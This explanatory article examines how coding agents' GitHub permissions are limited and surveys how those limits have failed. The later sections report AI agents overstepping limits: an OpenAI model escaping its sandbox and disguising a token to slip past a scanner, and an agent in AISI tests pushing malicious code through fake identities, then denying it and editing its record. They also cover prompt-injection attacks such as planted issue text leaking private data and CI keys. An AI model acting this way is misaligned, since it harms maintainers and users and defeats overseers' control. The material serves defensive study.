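Mara could avoid most of these problems by installing the date library's packages before the agent starts and giving it only the files it needs. She would then have little reason to allow network access while it works. Once she uploads the result or gives the agent a token to upload it, her GitHub account's permissions determine what can be changed.

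## How are an agent's rights in the repository restricted?

A sandbox controls what an agent can do on the computer where it runs, while the agent's access token controls what it can do in the project. When an agent on a developer's laptop uploads a branch, GitHub checks the token and the repository's rules on its own servers, then accepts or refuses the upload. These checks are the same whether or not the agent is sandboxed.

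### What a token can permit

Read access determines what an agent can leak from GitHub. A classic personal access token with general repository permission covers every repository its owner can open. Mara can instead create a fine-grained token that covers only the date library. Like a GitHub App restricted to the library, this token keeps the agent out of her private repository.

Write access normally covers a whole repository, so an agent that can upload one branch can also overwrite others. Projects narrow this with branch protection or rulesets, conditions that GitHub checks before accepting a change to a branch. Mara's library could require a pull request, one approval and passing tests before anything enters the main branch.

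An upload can also start CI workflows, which may have more rights than the agent. Each run gets a temporary credential called the `GITHUB_TOKEN` and may also receive secrets, such as the library's password for publishing new versions on PyPI. If the workflow gives this password to the job that runs the tests, an agent that has never seen the password could write a test that sends it to a stranger.

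Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* explains that projects can keep such a password in a protected environment and require someone to approve a job before it can use the password. Most actions that a program takes with the `GITHUB_TOKEN` don't start further workflows, but actions taken with a personal token or a GitHub App's token can.

The last right is to approve and merge. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, but according to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, repository owners and administrators can merge one that nobody has approved. The newsletter Main Branch reported that anyone with write access could also dismiss a review that was blocking a merge, until GitHub let projects choose who may do so. An agent with a maintainer's token may therefore be able to bypass the review meant to catch its mistakes.

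### The rules for Copilot's cloud agent

GitHub Copilot's cloud agent has built-in limits on all these rights. The table combines the rules in GitHub's current documentation and its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*. "No" means that GitHub documents no setting to relax the rule.

| Rule | What it guards against | Can the project relax it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads and changes only the repository where the task began | Leaks from other projects, or damage to them | Yes for reading, no for writing |
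| It can upload to only one branch per task | Changes to the main branch or to other people's work | No |
| It responds only to people with write access | Instructions from strangers | Only for automations |
| Workflows wait until someone with write access approves them | Unread code that runs with secrets or write access | Yes |
| It can't approve or merge a pull request | Changes that no person has accepted | No |
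| The person who asked for the change can't give a required approval | One person meeting a rule meant for two | No, but the project decides whether to require approvals |

Mara can widen the agent's read access through the repository's settings for MCP servers, but she can't hide any of the library's files from the agent. Copilot's content exclusions feature makes it ignore chosen files, but this doesn't apply to the cloud agent, which can still read and change them.

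For a new task, GitHub creates a branch whose name starts with `copilot/`. If someone mentions `@copilot` on an existing pull request, the agent can push to that pull request's branch instead. It can't run `git push` itself and has to use a simpler operation that GitHub provides.

The stranger's comment on the date bug would not reach the agent, because GitHub never gives the agent any comments from people without write access. Under a change described in GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025), even maintainers' comments have no effect unless they mention `@copilot`, so Mara and her colleague can discuss a patch without the agent treating their remarks as instructions.

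However, the bug report also came from a user without write access, and Mara gives it to the agent when she assigns the issue. GitHub removes hidden text from the report, such as HTML comments. A malicious instruction in the visible text would remain, so Mara needs to read the whole report before assigning the issue.

### Which rules are risky to relax?

Workflow approval slows the agent down because it can't get the project's test results until a person approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (March 2026) announced a setting that removes this wait. GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

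This could be unsafe even though Mara's test workflow uses no secrets, because workflows are files in the repository and the agent can propose changes to them. The agent could change a workflow to request the publishing password or write access, which is why GitHub tells reviewers to look closely at the `.github/workflows/` folder. If Mara first moved the password into an environment that requires approval, skipping the other approval would put the password at much less risk. She would still have to consider what a workflow with write access could change.

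GitHub doesn't let developers approve their own pull requests. But Copilot has its own account, so when a developer asks it to open a pull request, Copilot is the author. Without a special rule, the developer could approve a change that she had requested. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* therefore states that the requester's approval doesn't count towards the required number of approvals, and that another reviewer must approve the pull request.

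This works because GitHub records who gave Copilot the task. Suppose Mara runs a different agent through a GitHub App that she set up. The app's bot account would be the author, so the ordinary rule about authors would not stop her from approving the agent's work. She and her colleague would have to agree that whoever starts an agent doesn't approve the result.

A setting available since 1 September 2026 lets administrators count Copilot's code review as a required approval, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to chosen files. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot would also give full reviews to pull requests from its own cloud agent.

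It is unclear from GitHub's announcements whether Copilot may approve those pull requests. If so, Mara could ask for the date fix, Copilot could write and approve it, and Mara could merge it without her colleague opening the page. Her colleague could prevent this by letting Copilot approve only documentation changes.

The ban on merging applies to Copilot's cloud agent but not to every Copilot product. In the desktop Copilot app, the Agent Merge feature follows a pull request through its tests and reviews. Developers can allow it to complete the merge, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) reports.

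Automations start the cloud agent on a schedule or after an event, such as a new issue, without a person setting each task. By default, they ignore events from people without write access, but a project can change this, for example to have the agent examine every bug report. Strangers could then write part of the agent's instructions. GitHub lets the automation's creator choose which tools the automation can use, so Mara could allow it to comment on issues but not to change code.

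### Separating the agent from the write access

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can read the repository but can't change it. It prepares a list of proposed actions, and separate jobs check the list and carry out the permitted ones. The system has been in public preview since June, according to GitHub (2026), and works with agents including Copilot, Claude and Codex.

A maintainer describes the task in ordinary language in a Markdown file, with the permissions at the top. GitHub's tool turns this file into a normal workflow. For the date library, a simplified version of the permissions might be:

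```
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 1
  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The first part lets the agent read the code and the issues. The second lets later jobs open one pull request and post one comment. Combining the accounts in GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) and GitHub's *Security Architecture*, a run on the date bug would go as follows:

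1. The system checks whether the person who triggered the run has the right to do so. It also cleans the text of the issue, for example by replacing web addresses outside an allowlist with "(redacted)".
2. The agent reads the issue and the code, edits its own copy and runs the tests. It works in a container behind a firewall, and other containers hold the credentials for the AI model and for MCP servers.
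3. The agent saves its patch and its requests to a file. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
4. A second AI agent, with no write access, looks through the file for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds a threat, the run ends there.
5. Ordinary program code rejects actions that Mara hasn't listed, enforces the limits on number and removes unwanted content.
6. A separate job opens the pull request. Another job posts the comment, with permission to write to issues but not to code.

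GitHub designed this system on the assumption that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't. Hiding the secrets wouldn't stop an agent from flooding a project with pointless issues or posting offensive links. With the permissions above, even if a stranger took over the agent completely and made it request a hundred pull requests, the library would receive at most one.

The limit on the number of pull requests is much more dependable than the search for threats. A program can count pull requests exactly, but the second agent has to judge whether a patch is malicious. By default it uses the same AI engine as the first agent, so a trick that fools one might fool the other. Mara can add conventional scanners that look for passwords or known dangerous code patterns, but they would also miss a subtle error in date handling.

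The design also depends on the permissions people choose. If Mara gave the reading step a token for her private repository, the agent could copy unreleased code into its proposed patch. The checks might detect a password by its format, but private code looks much like any other code. GitHub acknowledges that the checks on proposed actions can't make up for a token with the wrong permissions.

ITdaily's *GitHub launches Agentic Workflows for automated repository management* reported at the launch of an earlier preview that the system never merged an agent's pull requests automatically, and that GitHub told people to use it at their own risk. Parts of the system may still change, since GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, which defines the step for permitted writes, is a working draft.

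### A stranger's agent and the owner's agent

An outside contributor's agent normally has far fewer rights in the library than Mara's does. It works on a fork, where it can change anything the contributor can, but it has only read access to the library. Opening a pull request doesn't give it more access. GitHub normally runs workflows on a fork's code with a read-only token and without the main project's secrets, unless a maintainer has chosen a trigger that grants more access.

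Agentic Workflows goes further and by default doesn't run at all in response to pull requests from forks. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, maintainers can make exceptions for forks owned by a particular organisation, or allow all forks "with caution".

The stranger's agent can therefore waste the maintainers' time or propose harmful code, but a maintainer has to accept that code before it enters the library. The contributor may be taking a greater risk than Mara. If their agent holds a broad personal token, which Mara can't restrict, and reads a malicious comment on the date bug, it could leak the contributor's private repositories.

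An agent with Mara's personal token faces none of the barriers that stop a stranger. It can upload directly to the library, start workflows with its uploads, and approve her colleague's pull requests in her name. Because Mara is the owner, it may also be able to merge its own patch without approval. She could apply the branch rules to administrators too, but an agent whose token includes administrator rights could switch the rules off.

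Her colleague would find it hard to notice any of this, because approvals and merges by the agent would look like Mara's own.

Some recent changes give people less reason to hand over a personal token. Main Branch reported that Copilot's command-line agent can now run in a workflow using the built-in `GITHUB_TOKEN`. Previously, people had to create a personal token and store it as a secret. Mara could also run Claude or Codex inside GitHub after enabling them in the repository's settings, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub enables multi-agent AI coding inside repository workflows* (2026).

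### The date fix under three sets of rights

Suppose the library's main branch requires one approval, but administrators can bypass the rule. The publishing password is an ordinary repository secret, and only the release workflow uses it. The agent could use Mara's broad personal token, a GitHub App's token for the library, or Agentic Workflows with the permissions shown above. The app can change code and open pull requests, but Mara hasn't allowed it to edit workflow files.

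| | Mara's personal token | App token for one repository | Read access with checked writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code it can read | Everything Mara can open | None | None |
| Branches it can change | Any branch, if it uses her power to bypass the rules | Any unprotected branch of the library | None directly; a later job creates a branch for the pull request |
| Do its changes start workflows? | Yes | Yes | Usually not, if the later job uses the `GITHUB_TOKEN` |
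| Can it obtain secrets? | Yes, by changing a workflow | Only if a workflow gives them to code it can change | Not during its own run |
| Can it merge its fix? | Yes, even without approval | Yes, after a person approves | No |
| Account on the pull request | Mara's | The app's bot account | GitHub's bot account for automated jobs |
| **Worst change** | A harmful release of the library under Mara's name | A harmful fix that a maintainer approves, or the loss of an unfinished branch | A harmful fix that a maintainer approves |
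| **Worst leak** | Her unreleased code and all the passwords | The publishing password, if a workflow exposes it | Little beyond what is already public |

If the agent has the personal token, the stranger's comment could still lead it to publish the private repository's passwords. The agent could also alter the date parser on the main branch and start a release, and every program that installed the new version would then run the altered code.

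The app token gives the agent no access to the private repository, but the publishing password is safe only as long as no workflow passes it to code that the agent can edit. If Mara's colleague later added the password to the test job, perhaps to check that publishing works, the agent could write a test that leaks it. Whoever received it could then bypass the approval rule by publishing a harmful version on PyPI without touching the repository.

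With checked writes, the agent has no private code to leak and no way to change a branch itself. A bad patch can still reach the main branch if a maintainer approves it. No restriction on the agent's token can prevent that, because the maintainer uses their own rights to accept the patch. The patch might also cause harm before it is approved, if Mara downloads it and runs its tests on her laptop.

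Mara would give up some convenience. Someone might have to start the library's tests manually on the new pull request, and a task that needed several related pull requests would exceed the limit of one. Neither limitation matters much for a small fix to the date parser, and the other two arrangements would give the agent everything it needs that the personal token would.

Copilot's cloud agent would fall between the app and the checked writes in how tightly it is restricted. It can push code without a separate job vetting it first, but only to its own branch, and by default workflows don't run on that code until a maintainer approves them. The agent also scans its work for passwords and other secrets before completing the pull request, unless an administrator has turned this off.

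### A label the submitter doesn't have to write

The bottom half of the table also shows a difference in labelling, because the token that determines an agent's rights also determines which account GitHub shows as the author of its pull request. If Mara gives the agent its own identity to restrict its rights, the reviewer sees a bot's name even if nobody adds a trailer.

Mara could instead create a personal token that covers only the library. It would protect her private repository as well as the app's token does, but the pull request would still appear under her name. A pull request from a GitHub App can also appear under her name if the app acts on her behalf instead of as itself.

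Bot names also differ in how clearly they identify an agent. The app's account could be called "date-library-claude", so the colleague would know which agent to expect. A pull request from Agentic Workflows that uses the built-in token comes from the general account for GitHub's automated jobs, which may also open pull requests for programs that don't use AI. The colleague can tell that software submitted the change, but needs the description or the workflow's log to learn that an agent wrote it.

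Copilot's cloud agent, which GitHub runs itself, has signed all its commits since April 2026, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). This signature shows that a commit came from the cloud agent, whereas Mara's signature can appear on commits made by either Mara or an agent.

The label can also reach people who never look at the pull request. When a project has GitHub generate its release notes, the entry for a change by the Copilot cloud agent now names the developer as well as Copilot, whereas earlier notes named only Copilot. An example in GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026) credits a developer "with" Copilot. GitHub introduced this to give developers recognition, but it also tells the project's users who asked for the change.

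Automations are an exception, because GitHub attributes their pull requests and uploads to the person who created the automation. This prevents Mara from approving work by an automation she created, but her colleague may see her name on a pull request that an agent opened overnight. The account no longer clearly shows that an agent did the work, so the colleague has to check the commits or the session log.

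A person can also resubmit the agent's code. If Mara downloads Copilot's branch, copies the changes and commits them herself, GitHub shows her as the author. She has to do this deliberately, though, whereas anyone can forget to add an Assisted-by line.

Rules about who may commit can exclude the agent with less access and admit the one with more, which is the opposite of what a project wants. Some projects accept commits only from a list of named authors. GitHub blocks Copilot's cloud agent, which has its own name and narrow rights, from a repository with such a rule. An agent that commits as Mara with her personal token would satisfy the rule, even though it can also access her private repository. If the rule is part of a ruleset, Mara can let Copilot bypass it. The exception would cover every rule in that ruleset, so the rule that requires an approval would need to be in a separate one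 to stay in force for Copilot.

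## How well have these limits held in practice?

Most of the documented failures began with a limit that someone left out, switched off or set wrongly. Only one of the main cases, at OpenAI, involved a model that got past a sandbox meant to stop it. Much of the evidence comes from demonstrations in which researchers attack their own test repositories. These show that an attack can work, but not that anyone has used it.

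### Demonstrations with planted text

In May 2025, researchers at Invariant Labs carried out almost exactly the attack that Mara's agent faces. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers connected Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, to the account through GitHub's MCP server. They planted instructions in a public issue and asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent then opened a public pull request containing details of a private project, along with the user's salary and plan to move to South America.

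*Attack via GitHub MCP server*, from heise online, explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it worked through the user's account. The attack did not exploit a bug in GitHub's software. Claude Desktop asked for confirmation before each action by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, or letting it use only one repository per session. The company sells software that enforces such rules, and argues that ordinary tokens are too rigid. For Mara's date fix, a token restricted to the library would work just as well. A session rule is more useful to someone who works in many repositories and doesn't want to create a token for each.

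Reading an issue before assigning it gives Mara only limited protection. In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, the security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a stranger could change an issue's text after the maintainer read it but before Copilot received it. GitHub responded in May 2025 by preventing pull requests to Copilot's branches from starting one risky type of workflow, and it restricted that type further in December. Both changes limit the damage a misled agent can do, but neither guarantees that the agent receives the text the maintainer read.

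Agents inside CI workflows are a more attractive target because they often have access to credentials. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a report published by the security company Aikido in December 2025, describes a test of the agent that sorted issues for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The issue-sorting agent had keys for Google's AI and cloud services and a GitHub token that could edit issues and pull requests. Google had restricted it to four commands, three of them for handling issues. In a private copy with test credentials, planted text still led the agent to publish its keys in an issue.

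Restricting the agent to a short list of commands didn't help because it could read secrets and write somewhere public, and it needed only one permitted command to copy the secrets there. Google fixed the repository within four days of Aikido's report.

By default, the workflow versions of Claude Code and Codex run only when someone with write access triggers them. Both have a setting that lets anyone trigger them, which Daelman calls "extremely dangerous" in Claude Code's case. For Codex, a project would also have to weaken a second setting.

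*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports a scan for such mistakes in 13,392 agent workflows from 10,792 repositories. The scanning program flagged 519 possible flaws. The researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable under their assumptions about the attacker, or about one for every 27 workflows. The program may have missed others, and the figure doesn't show how many of these flaws anyone has attacked.

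*GitInject* (2026) reports tests of eleven attack scenarios on real but temporary GitHub repositories. Agents from all four AI providers were vulnerable to at least one attack in the configurations tested. The most serious attacks relied on credentials that GitHub's standard step for downloading a repository had stored. So an agent can find credentials even if the project never gave it any directly.

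### A real attack: the Cline package

Cline is an open-source AI coding tool whose developers have celebrated five million installations. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the developers added a workflow in December 2025 in which Claude analysed every new issue. Any GitHub user could trigger it by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands.

The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not change the code. However, it shared a cache, a store of files that workflows reuse, with the nightly release workflow, which had the credentials for publishing Cline. A stranger who took over the first workflow could therefore tamper with files that the release workflow would later run.

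Khan found the flaw and reported it on 1 January. In *Clinejection* (2026), he describes several further attempts to reach the company before he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But the developers deleted the wrong token for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. They believed they had finished after checking a management page that showed no active tokens.

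On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It also installed openclaw, a legitimate program that users hadn't asked for. About eight hours later, Cline released a corrected version and revoked the token. Rizwan reports that the attacker didn't change the source code or the editor extensions and took no user data.

The unauthorised release certainly happened, but it is unclear whether the agent played a part in it. Khan saw signs that someone had tampered with the nightly workflow around the start of February. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. Cline's account presents the agent's flaw as the cause but includes no evidence connecting the flaw to the person who had the token.

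The read-only permission protected the repository, but the attacker published straight to npm, so requiring approval for changes to the main branch would have added nothing. Cline needed to separate the workflow that strangers could influence from the one that held its publishing credentials. It has since removed the issue-sorting agent, stopped using the cache in publishing workflows, and replaced its permanent npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run. Developers now also have to test that a revoked credential no longer works.

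### Agents that went too far by themselves

An agent can misuse its access even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model trained to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had it compete in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and it found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model got around the sandbox's block on outside access and opened the pull request.

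Those instructions were ordinary guidelines for contestants, and nobody had planted them to deceive the model, yet it followed them over its operator's orders. Prompt injection exploits the same confusion.

OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. The disclosure did little harm, but if the pull request had contained Mara's passwords, closing it would not have kept them secret either.

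OpenAI doesn't explain where the model got the GitHub credentials it needed. Without them, it could have reached GitHub but not opened a pull request, so keeping them from the model would have been a second barrier. In another task, the model disguised a token to get it past a scanner. Scanning for secrets, as Copilot's cloud agent does, therefore protects better against careless leaks than deliberate ones.

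OpenAI paused its internal use of the model, trained it to remember instructions better, and added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can stop it. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. OpenAI gives no numbers, and nobody outside the company has checked the result.

### Fake contributors in a government test

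The most serious case for open-source maintainers came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory that tests what advanced models can do, including whether they could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), released in August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two hacking challenges in simulated networks. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

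Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread across nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Nine in 43 isn't a reliable rate even for this test, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical paper, the agent found a public project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It opened a pull request containing malicious code, then used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. One fake account claimed to have reviewed the code independently. When someone publicly warned that the pull request contained malware, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

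This agent made up people instead of using a bot account or a real person's account. The Repairnator team had done the same with Luc Esape, but here no researcher checked the patch before submission. A rule requiring disclosure would have had no effect on the agent. The project's access limits still worked, because the agent had no write access and needed a real maintainer to accept the code.

AISI noticed the activity only when its security staff saw unusual traffic leaving a test machine. They stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no harm, but says that in several cases people's caution narrowly prevented it. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. Willison reports that the agent briefly gained access to that environment, so the code would have been dangerous on an unprotected laptop.

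How much does this say about ordinary coding agents? AISI's agents ran in virtual machines and did not break out of them. The institute had deliberately given them open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which detect and block dangerous requests. The table compares these conditions with the defaults of two coding agents:

| | AISI's tests | Codex on a laptop | Claude Code on a laptop |
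|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Solve a hacking challenge | Usually programming | Usually programming |
| Isolation at the start | Virtual machine | Local sandbox | None; the sandbox is optional |
| Internet access for commands | Open | Blocked | Open, though the agent normally asks before running a command |
| Developer's cyber filters | Off | On | On |

AISI's tests are unusual in their task and their missing filters, but not in their open internet access, which Copilot's local sandbox also allows by default.

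The instructions also contributed to the misbehaviour. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people, because it hadn't thought this necessary. In some runs, a mistake in the task description led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI still doesn't know how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

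Willison found the incident "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing filters. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader discussion of how to test such agents safely. AISI is now adding live monitoring to its cyber tests, along with the detailed network restrictions it already had in all its other tests.

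AISI knew that its agents were online, but in four other incidents that Anthropic describes, testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Cline's developers made a similar error when they trusted a page that listed no active tokens. In both cases, trying the forbidden action once would have shown that the limit didn't exist.

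### How often do agents follow planted instructions?

Incidents don't show how often limits work, because people rarely report failed attacks. Controlled tests give better numbers, but these vary widely with the design.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports tests in which a repository's files contained malicious instructions, with about 40 runs for most combinations of agent, task and wording. When the user asked the agent to set up the project, the attack succeeded in 31 per cent of runs with Codex and the model GPT-5.4. It succeeded in 17 per cent with the same model in another agent, OpenCode, so the software around the model may also matter. The rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 was about 6 per cent. It rose to 14 per cent when the request was vague and full of typing errors, but with so few runs the difference is only about three successes.

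A public competition produced much lower rates. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, in settings that included coding. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, and the success rate for individual models ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent. Participants also had to hide the attack from the user, and the total includes all their failed experiments, whereas researchers often test a smaller set of prepared attacks.

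Even the lowest of these rates is a problem for a public project, because a stranger can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a maintainer would probably notice 200 strange issues, but an attacker could spread the attempts across many projects.

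An agent that follows a planted instruction may still not leak anything. *INFUSE* (2026), which tests agents with 56 handwritten attacks, notes that in real use the result would depend on each system's controls on outgoing connections.

### What does isolation add?

*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tests those controls by running 74 attacks against different protections, assuming that the attacker already controls the agent. With no protection, all 74 succeeded, as the researchers intended. An allowlist of commands, file paths and internet hosts stopped only eight.

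Their own design combines a sandbox with a separate program that checks sensitive requests. It blocked 58 attacks, referred 14 to a person and let two through. Without the sandbox, the checking program failed against all ten attacks that went around it. These results are encouraging, but the same team devised the attacks and the defence, and the 14 referrals give no protection if the user approves them without reading.

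The tests also confirm that attacks can get around ordinary command sandboxes by planting files in the project for the developer to run later outside the sandbox. All eight attacks of this kind succeeded.

Strict isolation can also stop useful work. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, saw no harm from attacks under a restrictive sandbox, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 legitimate tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in another. When they let a separate program send approved uploads for the agent, the legitimate uploads worked again, but two attacks also succeeded by hiding a secret in an upload to the approved service. Mara faces the same problem when she permits `github.com`.

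Singh and Srinivasa then allowed only uploads that matched an expected text exactly. This stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless uploads because their formatting differed. Ignoring formatting fixed this in a follow-up of only four runs. The method suits a status report whose contents someone can predict, but it wouldn't suit a bug fix, because Mara doesn't know in advance what the patch should say.

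Some developers rely on a written warning instead. When researchers reported that the agent OpenHands could load malicious instructions from a repository, its developers added a warning that such content was untrusted, according to *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026). *CARI* (2026) measured how well warnings work against misleading test failures and other program output:

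| Model and instruction | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, general warning | 94.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, strict security policy | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general warning | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, strict security policy | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning was clearly inadequate. The strict policy, which listed forbidden kinds of action, stopped most attacks, but under it GPT-5.4-mini completed only about a fifth of the legitimate tasks. Neither instruction reduced the agent's access, so any attack that got through could use all of it.

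### Which failures needed tighter rights, and which needed review?

Narrower access would have prevented most of the leaks and unauthorised releases, whereas review would often have come too late:

| Case | Limit that could have prevented it | Could review have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Private data in a public pull request (demonstration) | A token for one repository | Only before the agent opened the pull request |
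| Keys published in an issue (demonstration) | No access to the keys | Only before the agent edited the issue |
| Unauthorised Cline release | Separate workflows, or revoking the right token | No, because the attacker didn't go through the repository |
| OpenAI's result on public GitHub | No GitHub credentials for the agent, or a stronger sandbox | Only before the agent opened the pull request |
| Malicious pull request in AISI's test | A network allowlist without GitHub | Yes, and a maintainer did |

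Secrets need access limits because nobody can take them back once they are public. Maintainers can still reject a harmful code change in a pull request, since it has no effect on the main branch until somebody merges it.

Some harmful changes also fall within an agent's permissions. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* describes a test in which Codex wrote settings files that redirected a package installer to an attacker's server. Codex had permission to write in the folder containing the files, so its sandbox allowed them, as designed. Blocking all such files would have stopped this attack, but projects have legitimate uses for them. Mara's colleague would have to notice the unfamiliar address when reviewing the change, and Mara would have to notice it earlier, before installing any packages on her laptop. Someone would also have to notice if a date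 parser passed its tests but read some dates wrongly.

Some limits can be applied only by whoever runs the agent. AISI could have blocked its agents from GitHub, but the maintainer who received the malicious pull request had no control over AISI's network. A project that receives code from an unknown contributor's agent has to rely on its reviewers, who should run that code in their own sandbox.
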